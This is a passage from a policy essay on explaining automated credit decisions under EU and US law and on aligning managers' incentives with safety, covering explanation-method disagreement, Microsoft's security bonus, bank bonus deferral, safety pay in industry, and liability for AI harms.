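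The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Without that ruling, a scoring agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

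In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision, and that a company might do this by saying how much different data would have changed the result.

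A company also can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. If the ruling had included a blanket exception for trade secrets, lenders could have escaped the duty by buying secret models.

Enforcing the right can take years. The Vienna court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022 and got its answer three years later. Few people would pursue a ten-euro contract for that long, so a company that gives poor explanations will usually face no consequences unless a regulator acts.

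### The newer European rights

A lender could avoid the GDPR's duty to explain by having an employee make a genuine final decision. Two newer laws make this harder. One is the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Under the directive, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and have a person review the decision.

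Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that evaluates creditworthiness, to make a decision that seriously harms them. This right also covers decisions in which a person takes part.

Article 86 has applied since the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported banks' relief at the delay. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the postponement until December 2027 for systems like credit scoring covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

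A lender could argue that it does not owe applicants an explanation because no system legally counts as high-risk yet. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A court might well reject the argument, because Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duty to tell people that a lender is using a high-risk system is also postponed, so for now some applicants may have a right to an explanation without knowing that AI had any part in the decision.

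| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the person can learn | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit refusals, whether by a person or a machine | Specific main reasons | 1970s |
| GDPR | Decisions that a machine makes alone, with serious effects | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments involving automated processing | Logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | November 2026 |
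| AI Act, Article 86 | Seriously harmful decisions based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right (SpringLex, 2024). The directive will therefore probably govern most consumer loans, leaving Article 86 to cover decisions such as hiring and some mortgages. The GDPR may change, because a proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

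### Why one refusal can have several main reasons

All these laws assume that a lender can identify why its model refused someone. This can be difficult even when the model is a simple formula. Suppose a lender calculates

Score = 4 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of available credit used + income in thousands

and approves anyone who scores at least zero. An applicant with 3 years of history, 60% credit use and an income of $50,000 scores 12 − 120 + 50 = −58, so the lender refuses.

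To find the main reason for a denial, the lender can compare the applicant with someone it approved and see which factor accounts for most of the difference in their scores, but the answer depends on which approved applicant it chooses.

| | Applicant | Typical approved borrower | Applicant's shortfall | Another approved borrower | Applicant's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 3 | 12 | 36 points | 10 | 28 points |
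| Credit used | 60% | 40% | 40 points | 50% | 20 points |
| Income | $50,000 | $70,000 | 20 points | $80,000 | 30 points |
| Total score | −58 | 38 | 96 points | 20 | 78 points |

The applicant's main problem is credit use when compared with the typical borrower, but income when compared with the other borrower. Both answers are correct, and publishing the formula would not determine which one the letter should give.

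The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare an applicant with either the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The Court of Justice suggested telling applicants what would have changed the result, which requires no comparison borrower. The applicant needs 58 more points, and could get them by reducing credit use to 31%, earning $108,000, or having 17.5 years of credit history. But the lender still has to choose which of these to mention. Credit use would be the most helpful, because paying off debt is usually easier than doubling an income, and a credit history lengthens only with time.

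Complex models add a further difficulty because their factors interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 30 points from anyone who has both less than five years of history and credit use above 50%. The applicant now scores −88. Changing either factor to match the typical borrower would remove the whole deduction, so the deduction could be attributed to either one. If the lender changes history first, history accounts for 66 points and credit use for 40. If it changes credit use first, credit use accounts for 70 and history for 36. The main reason depends on the order of the calculation, even though the comparison borrower is the same.

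One popular method, SHAP, averages over all possible orders. Here it would assign 51 points to history and 55 to credit use. That is a reasonable way to divide the points between the two factors, but it makes credit use the "main" reason by only four points.

### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to eight predictive models, using four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed about which factors mattered. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Many had no principled way to resolve them and relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

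*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the factors in the same order, about 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The two comparisons in the first credit example have a correlation of −1 because one ranks the factors as credit use, history, income and the other reverses that order.

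The methods can disagree without any of them being broken. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how the methods measure effects and in the baseline they use, which here is the comparison borrower. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and are meant to calculate the same thing. But it also cites a proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so better software won't remove the need to choose.

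*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can train a model so that different methods of explaining its decisions agree more often. This would make a lender's reasons more consistent, although explanations that agree can still be unhelpful to the applicant.

Martens, Goethals and colleagues point out that what counts as a good explanation depends on its purpose and audience. A firm that can choose among several defensible explanations can favour those that make its model look good. A regulator could limit that freedom by specifying the comparison group. If every lender had to compare refused applicants with those who were narrowly approved, an inspector could recalculate the reasons given in a random sample of refusal letters, much as engineers re-measured pollution in Gujarat. The choice of group would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the regulator would make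 it instead of the lender.

### An economic argument against full explanations

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, argue that compulsory explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. The possible harm they identify comes from competition. Critics of explanation duties usually say that they are expensive or make models less accurate, but the paper assumes that neither problem occurs.

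In their model, two firms sell a product such as a loan. Apart from a fixed amount that doesn't affect the choice between the firms, a customer's benefit from buying is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d.

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer values quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that doesn't suit them. In that term, d is the distance between the kind of explanation the firm gives and the kind the customer wants, t is how much customers mind that distance, and ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for a full one. A full explanation suits every customer, so the last term is zero when ξ is 1.

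Suppose the worst mismatch would cost a customer $100 if the firms explained nothing. At half the full level of explanation, it would cost $50, so a firm could charge its best-matched customers up to $50 more than an otherwise identical rival. At the full level, the firms can no longer attract customers by offering different kinds of explanation. They may then cut prices until neither can cover its costs and both leave the market, so customers lose the product.

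Firms have a reason to stop short of full explanations even when explaining is free. When the two firms use different methods and customers care a lot about explanations, an unregulated firm in the model chooses

ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt),

where β measures the cost of quality. If βt is 0.25, the firm provides 89% of a full explanation. The level approaches 100% as customers care more.

The paper's title overstates its results. Mohammadi and colleagues find that a compulsory level of explanation generally leaves society at least as well off as a voluntary one, provided the regulator chooses the level well. The harm comes from requiring full explanations in the wrong market. None of the laws in the table above requires anything close to a full explanation, and American lenders usually give only a few reasons.

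The model also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, which makes it a poor guide to credit refusals. Nobody in it ends up without a loan, so it leaves out the benefit of discovering that a refusal was based on a mistake, or of learning how to qualify next time. Real lenders also compete on branches, speed and reputation, which would help them stay in business even if they all gave full explanations. In the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues judge policies only by their effect on customers, and still find that firms in an unregulated market can settle on partial explanations.

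### Whether the duty changes which models lenders use

The Senate committee's 1976 argument was about incentives. A lender that knows it will have to explain its refusals may choose a different model before it has refused anyone. This would counteract the pressure that Kirshner and Lawson found in their experiments, where growth goals made people more willing to give up explainability. The duty to explain might also discourage lenders from using factors that would look bad in a refusal letter, such as where an applicant shops.

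Some evidence suggests that the duty has had this effect. Mohammadi and colleagues report that American rules on giving reasons pushed the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce more explainable models. After the 2022 circular, a law firm's article in the National Law Review said it was "crucial" for lenders to understand their algorithms' reasoning if they wanted to avoid enforcement. But neither source compares lenders that had to give reasons with similar lenders that did not, so they can't show how many lenders chose a simpler model because of the law.

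The effect probably depends on how much accuracy a lender would give up by using a simpler model. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research suggesting that simple models often do as well as complex ones on the kind of data lenders use. But Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network on 20,000 loan applications at one lender in southern Europe and found a noticeable gap. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the simple model would rate the defaulter as riskier 73.4% of the time, and the neural network 79.2%.

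Suppose this extra accuracy saves a lender $5 million a year in bad loans. If explaining the neural network costs $1 million a year in staff time and lawsuits, the lender will still use the network. The duty would change the lender's choice only if that cost rose above $5 million a year.

That cost depends mainly on what regulators accept as an explanation. Programs such as SHAP are free and work on almost any model, so if a regulator accepts their output, the duty costs the lender very little. The 2022 circular set a higher standard. It warned that such methods only approximate the model, and said lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which might be impossible for some models. This part of the guidance was the most likely to affect lenders' choice of model, and the bureau has withdrawn it. A court could still read the same requirement into the Act, but a lender choosing a model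 today can't be sure that one will.

Simpler models may also be somewhat fairer, but they can still be biased. In Alcarva's data, the simple model approved applicants from a disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of others, compared with 0.58 for the neural network. Both ratios are well below the four-fifths threshold that American agencies have used for hiring. Adjusting the models to reduce bias raised the ratio to about 0.85 with little loss of accuracy. A duty to explain decisions would not have prompted that adjustment, because a letter to one applicant doesn't show how the lender treats everyone else.

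### Whether applicants benefit

A specific reason could help a refused applicant correct a mistake, qualify for a later loan, or challenge an unfair decision. Researchers would struggle to measure how often reasons help in these ways in the United States, because lenders there have owed reasons to all refused applicants for decades, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Europe may provide better evidence if some countries are late in applying the Consumer Credit Directive. Researchers could then compare how often refused applicants get a decision reversed in those countries and in countries that applied it on time.

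SmarterArticles describes several papers from 2026 that cast doubt on whether explanations do much good. In one, three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. In the credit example, an explanation can show the applicant that high credit use lowered their score by 40 points, but not whether people with high credit use are more likely to default. If the lender has given that factor too much weight, the explanation will accurately describe a bad decision. This is an argument about what the methods can do, not a measurement of what happened to applicants.

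The case for the duty is stronger when the mistake is in the data. If a lender has recorded an income of $50,000 as $5,000 and gives low income as the reason for refusal, the applicant has a good chance of noticing the error. An auditor who sees only the lender's records might not. But a letter that says only "income" may not be enough, because an applicant who earns $50,000 could easily believe that their real income was too low. The lender would need to state the figure it used, and the ruling in CK's case supports requiring this much more clearly than Regulation B does.

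## Changing pay, deferral and penalties

Incentive redesign aims to change what managers gain or lose, such as the bonus of the manager who launched the lending model. A duty to explain loan refusals leaves that bonus unchanged. Microsoft has tied part of its executives' pay to security since 2024. Security here means protection from hackers, but that work competes with new products for engineers' time in much the same way as work on AI fairness or safety. Banks and industrial firms have tried for much longer to reward caution through pay, with mixed results.

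### Microsoft's security bonus

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, breaching 22 organisations and targeting hundreds of people, including the US Commerce Secretary (Claims Journal, 2024). The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyberattacks, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024). The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had "deprioritized" investment in security and rigorous risk management.

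Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. That August, Tom Warren of The Verge reported on an internal memo that made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, with consequences for promotions, raises and bonuses. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the company's security failures, and received about $5.2 million, roughly half what the formula would have given him. But his total pay still rose, to $79 million according to Windows Central, because most of it was in shares.

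Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, which it sends shareholders before their annual vote, shows how much of Nadella's pay depended on security in the following year.

| Part of Nadella's pay, fiscal 2025 | Target | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Cash bonus for financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus for security | $0.75 million | Directors' assessment |
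| Cash bonus for products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | Directors' assessment |
| Shares | $50 million | Revenue growth and returns to shareholders |

The directors gave Nadella 140% of the target for security, or $1.05 million, which was about 1% of his reported pay of $96.5 million. A score of zero would have cost him the $1.05 million, and the maximum score would have earned him only another $450,000.

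Growth affected Nadella's pay much more than security did. Revenue from Azure and Microsoft's other cloud services grew by 34.58%, against a target of 36.76%, which reduced the payout on that measure to 85.52%. The measure carries 35% of the weight in the share awards, and each year's results count towards a third of each of three $50 million awards. Missing the target by about two percentage points therefore cost Nadella shares worth roughly $2.5 million at their target value, more than twice the whole security payment, before an adjustment for shareholder returns.

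A bad enough breach would also reduce the value of those shares, giving Nadella another financial reason to care about security. But investors don't reliably punish breaches, and Microsoft's share price rose in the year after the 2023 hack became public. The change to staff reviews may matter more than the executive bonus, because it applies to the engineers and managers who decide every week whether to fix a flaw or finish a feature.

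Microsoft reports that it has put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its Secure Future Initiative and made progress in all six of the initiative's areas. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) calls security and quality "non-negotiable". The engineering effort is large, but its size doesn't show whether attacks became less likely to succeed. In July 2025, just after the end of the fiscal year in which Nadella earned his 140%, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organisations. An earlier patch had not fully fixed the flaws.

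One breach can't show that the policy failed, since Microsoft is a constant target and much of its code is old. Nobody appears to have compared its security before and after the change while separating the effect of pay from that of the 34,000 engineers. The Cyber Safety Review Board would have been well placed to make that comparison, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025. Nadella's pay fell by about 6% in fiscal 2026, to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that weaker Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus.

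### Deferred bonuses in banking

Microsoft pays its security bonus soon after the year ends, but the harm from a careless decision may take years to appear. Bank regulators faced this problem after the financial crisis of 2007–08, because bankers had earned large bonuses on investments that later collapsed. UK rules require banks to defer part of the bonuses of staff who can expose the bank to serious risk. If a problem emerges, the bank can cancel the deferred part (malus) or reclaim money it has already paid (clawback).

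Malus is usually easier to enforce because the bank still has the money. With clawback, the bank may have to sue a former employee who has already spent it. Both also depend on what the policy allows as grounds for using them. Microsoft's policy lets it recover pay from an executive who committed, knew of or was wilfully blind to a significant legal or compliance violation. An executive who underfunded security might have done none of these.

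In October 2025, the UK loosened its deferral rules. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and PRA joint policy reform* (2025) explains that the minimum deferral period fell to four years, from seven for some senior managers and five for other staff. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. Previously, the 60% rate applied to the whole of a bonus above £500,000. A senior manager with a £1 million bonus used to have £600,000 deferred, and now has £468,000:

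0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £340,000 = £468,000.

The deferred money can also reach senior managers sooner. The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025) describes a change that lets it vest gradually from the start instead of from the third year. If the manager receives £117,000 of it each year, only £234,000 is left to cancel when a problem emerges just after the second payment.

Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods* reports that the regulators defended the shorter period by pointing out that about 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years had come to light within four years. The other 30% would appear after the bank had paid the whole bonus. But the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* also tightens one part of the system, by strongly encouraging banks to reduce bonuses for failures of risk management and requiring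 them to consider how senior managers have performed against the regulator's priorities.

### Whether deferral reduces risk-taking

Most of the direct evidence comes from laboratories. In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between investments under different bonus schemes. A bonus that rose with profits but did not fall with losses encouraged people to take risks. Malus and a cap on bonuses both reduced risk-taking. But Bank Underground's *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019) explains that these effects weakened or disappeared when participants had to hit a high performance target to earn any bonus. Someone about to miss such a target has little bonus to lose and may be able to earn one only by gambling.

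A second experiment, by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, examined rivalry among 253 participants. Participants took greater risks when their bonuses depended on beating their peers, and malus and the cap then did much less to restrain them. However, they took less risk when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss, even when individuals also competed with each other. That condition resembles a prevention-focused goal with a financial reward.

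An AI team with an ambitious launch target and a close rival would face both conditions that weakened malus in these experiments. But the participants chose investments for an imaginary bank in a short session, and real managers also have careers and reputations to protect.

There is less evidence from real banks. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) reports that no study had clearly identified how the cap affected the risks individual bankers took, because researchers lacked the data. Banks responded to the cap, which the UK abolished in 2023, by raising fixed pay. This partly defeated the policy's purpose, because a bank can cancel or reclaim a bonus after a bad decision but not a salary. Bank Underground also describes a study of six large UK banks that found some evidence that deferral raised total pay. Bankers may have demanded more money in return for waiting, which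 would partly compensate them for having their bonuses at risk.

### A manager's launch bonus

Reclaiming a bonus may do little if the firm still pays much more for a risky decision than for a careful one. Suppose a manager earns 100 for launching an AI system on time and 60 for launching it late after more testing. The chance of serious harm is 10% after an on-time launch and 2% after a late one. If the firm reclaims the whole bonus whenever serious harm occurs, the manager's expected pay is

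On time: 100 × 0.90 = 90

Late: 60 × 0.98 = 58.8.

The manager is still much better off launching on time, because waiting costs them 40 for certain, while launching on time raises the chance of losing the bonus by only 8 percentage points.

The firm could add a personal penalty, F, for serious harm. The manager is indifferent between the two dates when

90 − 0.10F = 58.8 − 0.02F,

which gives F = 390. This is nearly four times the on-time bonus, and the manager would have to pay it in addition to losing the bonus. Many managers could not pay, and those who could would have a strong reason to hide any harm. If only 70% of harms came to light in time, the necessary penalty would rise to about 604.

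Paying 100 for either date is much cheaper. If the firm can still reclaim bonuses, the late launch is then worth 98 and the on-time launch 90, so the manager prefers to wait. Even a late bonus of 92 is enough, because 92 × 0.98 is just over 90. Equal bonuses also work when harm is harder to detect. At a 70% detection rate, the late launch is worth 98.6 and the on-time launch 93.

The multitask model also supports narrowing the gap between the bonus for a risky success and the bonus for a cautious one. UK regulators tell banks how long to defer bonuses but largely let them set the size of this gap, which may matter more than another year of deferral.

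A manager who gets the same bonus whether or not a launch is delayed may keep testing a harmless product for months, so the firm still needs someone to decide when the testing is good enough. If that person's bonus depends on the launch date, they will have an incentive to cut testing short, which equal bonuses were meant to remove.

### Pay for safety in industry

Industrial firms have long included safety in executive bonuses. EHS Daily Advisor reports an older survey in which more than 90% of energy and utilities companies linked chief executives' bonuses to environmental, health and safety measures. Companies that did this most often set aside only 5% to 10% of the bonus for such a measure, so Microsoft's 10% for security is fairly ordinary.

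There is some evidence that executive pay affects workers' safety. At American firms, workers tend to be injured less often where executives' pay depends on workplace safety, and more often where bonuses respond strongly to company performance. A company that already takes safety seriously may be more likely to pay its executives for it, so these correlations do not show that the pay prevented injuries.

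A change in accounting rules provides a somewhat better test. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* examined violations of workplace rules at 1,916 American firms from 2000 to 2018. Stock options can encourage executives to take risks, because executives gain when the share price rises but cannot lose more than the option's value when it falls. From 2005, firms had to count share-based pay as an expense, and many used fewer options. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that workplace violations then fell. Because the accounting change was not a response to workplace safety, the fall is less likely to reflect safer firms choosing different pay. The finding suggests that a firm might do more for safety by removing a reward for risk than by adding a small bonus for caution.

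Bonuses for low injury counts can also lead workers to hide injuries. If each member of a ten-person crew loses $500 whenever someone reports an injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs nine colleagues a total of $4,500. Reported injuries could then fall without any reduction in actual injuries. SHRM's *Tying safety performance to incentive pay can backfire* warned that the US workplace safety regulator would view a cash bonus tied to past injuries as potentially discouraging reporting. In October 2018, the regulator clarified that employers may pay such bonuses if they take adequate steps to keep workers willing to report.

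Even honest injury counts can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on the site's low rate of personal injuries, from which they could learn little about the condition of its equipment. A firm that pays AI teams for having few reported incidents could make the same mistake. Its chatbot might give fewer rude answers every month, but the firm would not learn from this whether the chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

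Some firms therefore pay for safety work instead of low injury counts. According to WorldatWork, the chemical companies Dow and LyondellBasell consider audit results, completed training and managers' involvement in safety programmes when setting pay. The SHRM article also suggests rewarding workers for reporting near misses. Paying for safety work removes the reason to stay silent, but people can attend training without learning anything, or report trivial near misses to earn the reward. A firm can reduce this problem by having someone outside the team check a sample of the work.

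### Pay at AI developers

No frontier developer appears to have disclosed an executive bonus that depends on a measured safety or fairness result for its AI. Microsoft comes close by crediting Nadella, in its description of executives' performance, with promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion", one of several achievements under culture, and its president, Brad Smith, with strengthening responsible AI practices. But responsible AI has no weight or target of its own. The directors could reduce a score because of a harmful AI product, but the bonus formula doesn't require them to.

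Other public companies mostly reward executives for adopting or developing AI. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI as a Performance Metric* describes a bonus goal at Recursion Pharmaceuticals, weighted at about 16.7%, to "lead the data and AI revolution" in developing treatments. That wording closely resembles the ambitious language that made people less concerned about fairness in Kirshner and Lawson's experiments. *AI in Incentive Plans*, also from the Forum, describes a financial firm that combines AI governance with adoption and deployment milestones. An executive could do well on such a combined goal by deploying quickly, even if they governed AI poorly.

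Some rewards for responsible AI exist below executive level, such as the documentation targets that Deng and colleagues describe. But an engineer with such a target may still work for an executive whose bonus depends on growth.

Shares create another conflict of interest, particularly for staff who decide whether a model is safe to launch. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* proposes paying these staff in cash. If an evaluator owns $2 million of the developer's shares, a negative report that delays a launch and reduces the share price by 5% would cost the evaluator $100,000. Shares also lose value after a disaster, which gives the evaluator some reason for caution, but the loss from a delay is immediate and the disaster may never happen.

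One reader objected that developers pay in shares partly because they lack cash. This is a serious problem for a start-up, but the largest developers could afford to pay a few dozen evaluators entirely in cash. Evaluators with no shares would still depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, so someone independent of the product teams would need to control those too.

### Making the firm pay for harm

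All of these changes to pay depend on a firm wanting its managers to be more careful, and it may not want that if the harm falls on other people. Liability, a legal duty to compensate those people, gives the firm a financial reason to change its bonuses itself.

Suppose launching early earns a firm an extra $10 million but raises the chance of a $200 million harm to the public from 2% to 10%. This adds $16 million in expected harm. A firm that will never have to pay for the harm launches early, while one that will have to pay for all of it waits and has good reason to stop offering its manager 40 more for launching on time. The regulator then does not need to know how much testing is enough, because the firm bears the cost of misjudging this.

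American evidence on workplace injuries gives this argument some support. Injuries are more common at firms that only just meet investors' earnings expectations, which suggests that managers compromise safety to meet them. The connection is weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation.

Liability works less well when victims can't identify or prove the cause of their harm. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a biased tool caused the rejection. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. It covers injuries and damaged property, but not discrimination by itself. Lawsuits can also take longer than a manager stays in the job, so the firm's liability affects a manager's choice only if the firm changes that manager's pay.

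A rare disaster raises a different objection, because it may cost more than the firm is worth. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose further testing costs $500 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. The testing prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is worth doing for society. But a firm worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the testing saves it only $100 million in expected liability. The firm will skip the testing even if the law makes it liable for the whole disaster. The fines under California's SB 53 would barely change this.

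The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that a firm pays for the risk of disaster while it still can. In the example, the harm exceeds what the firm can pay by $900 billion. If the testing also prevented ten small accidents for every disaster, a court would have to add $90 billion to the damages for each small accident to make up the difference. No court is likely to do that, but a smaller award would still make the firm more careful.

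Weil also recommends compulsory insurance. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge careless firms more. American nuclear operators already have to buy insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund, but the law caps their total liability. Insurers would have to price coverage for AI disasters that have never happened, and they can go bankrupt too. A government that wants developers to test for harms of that size would have to require the testing before launch.
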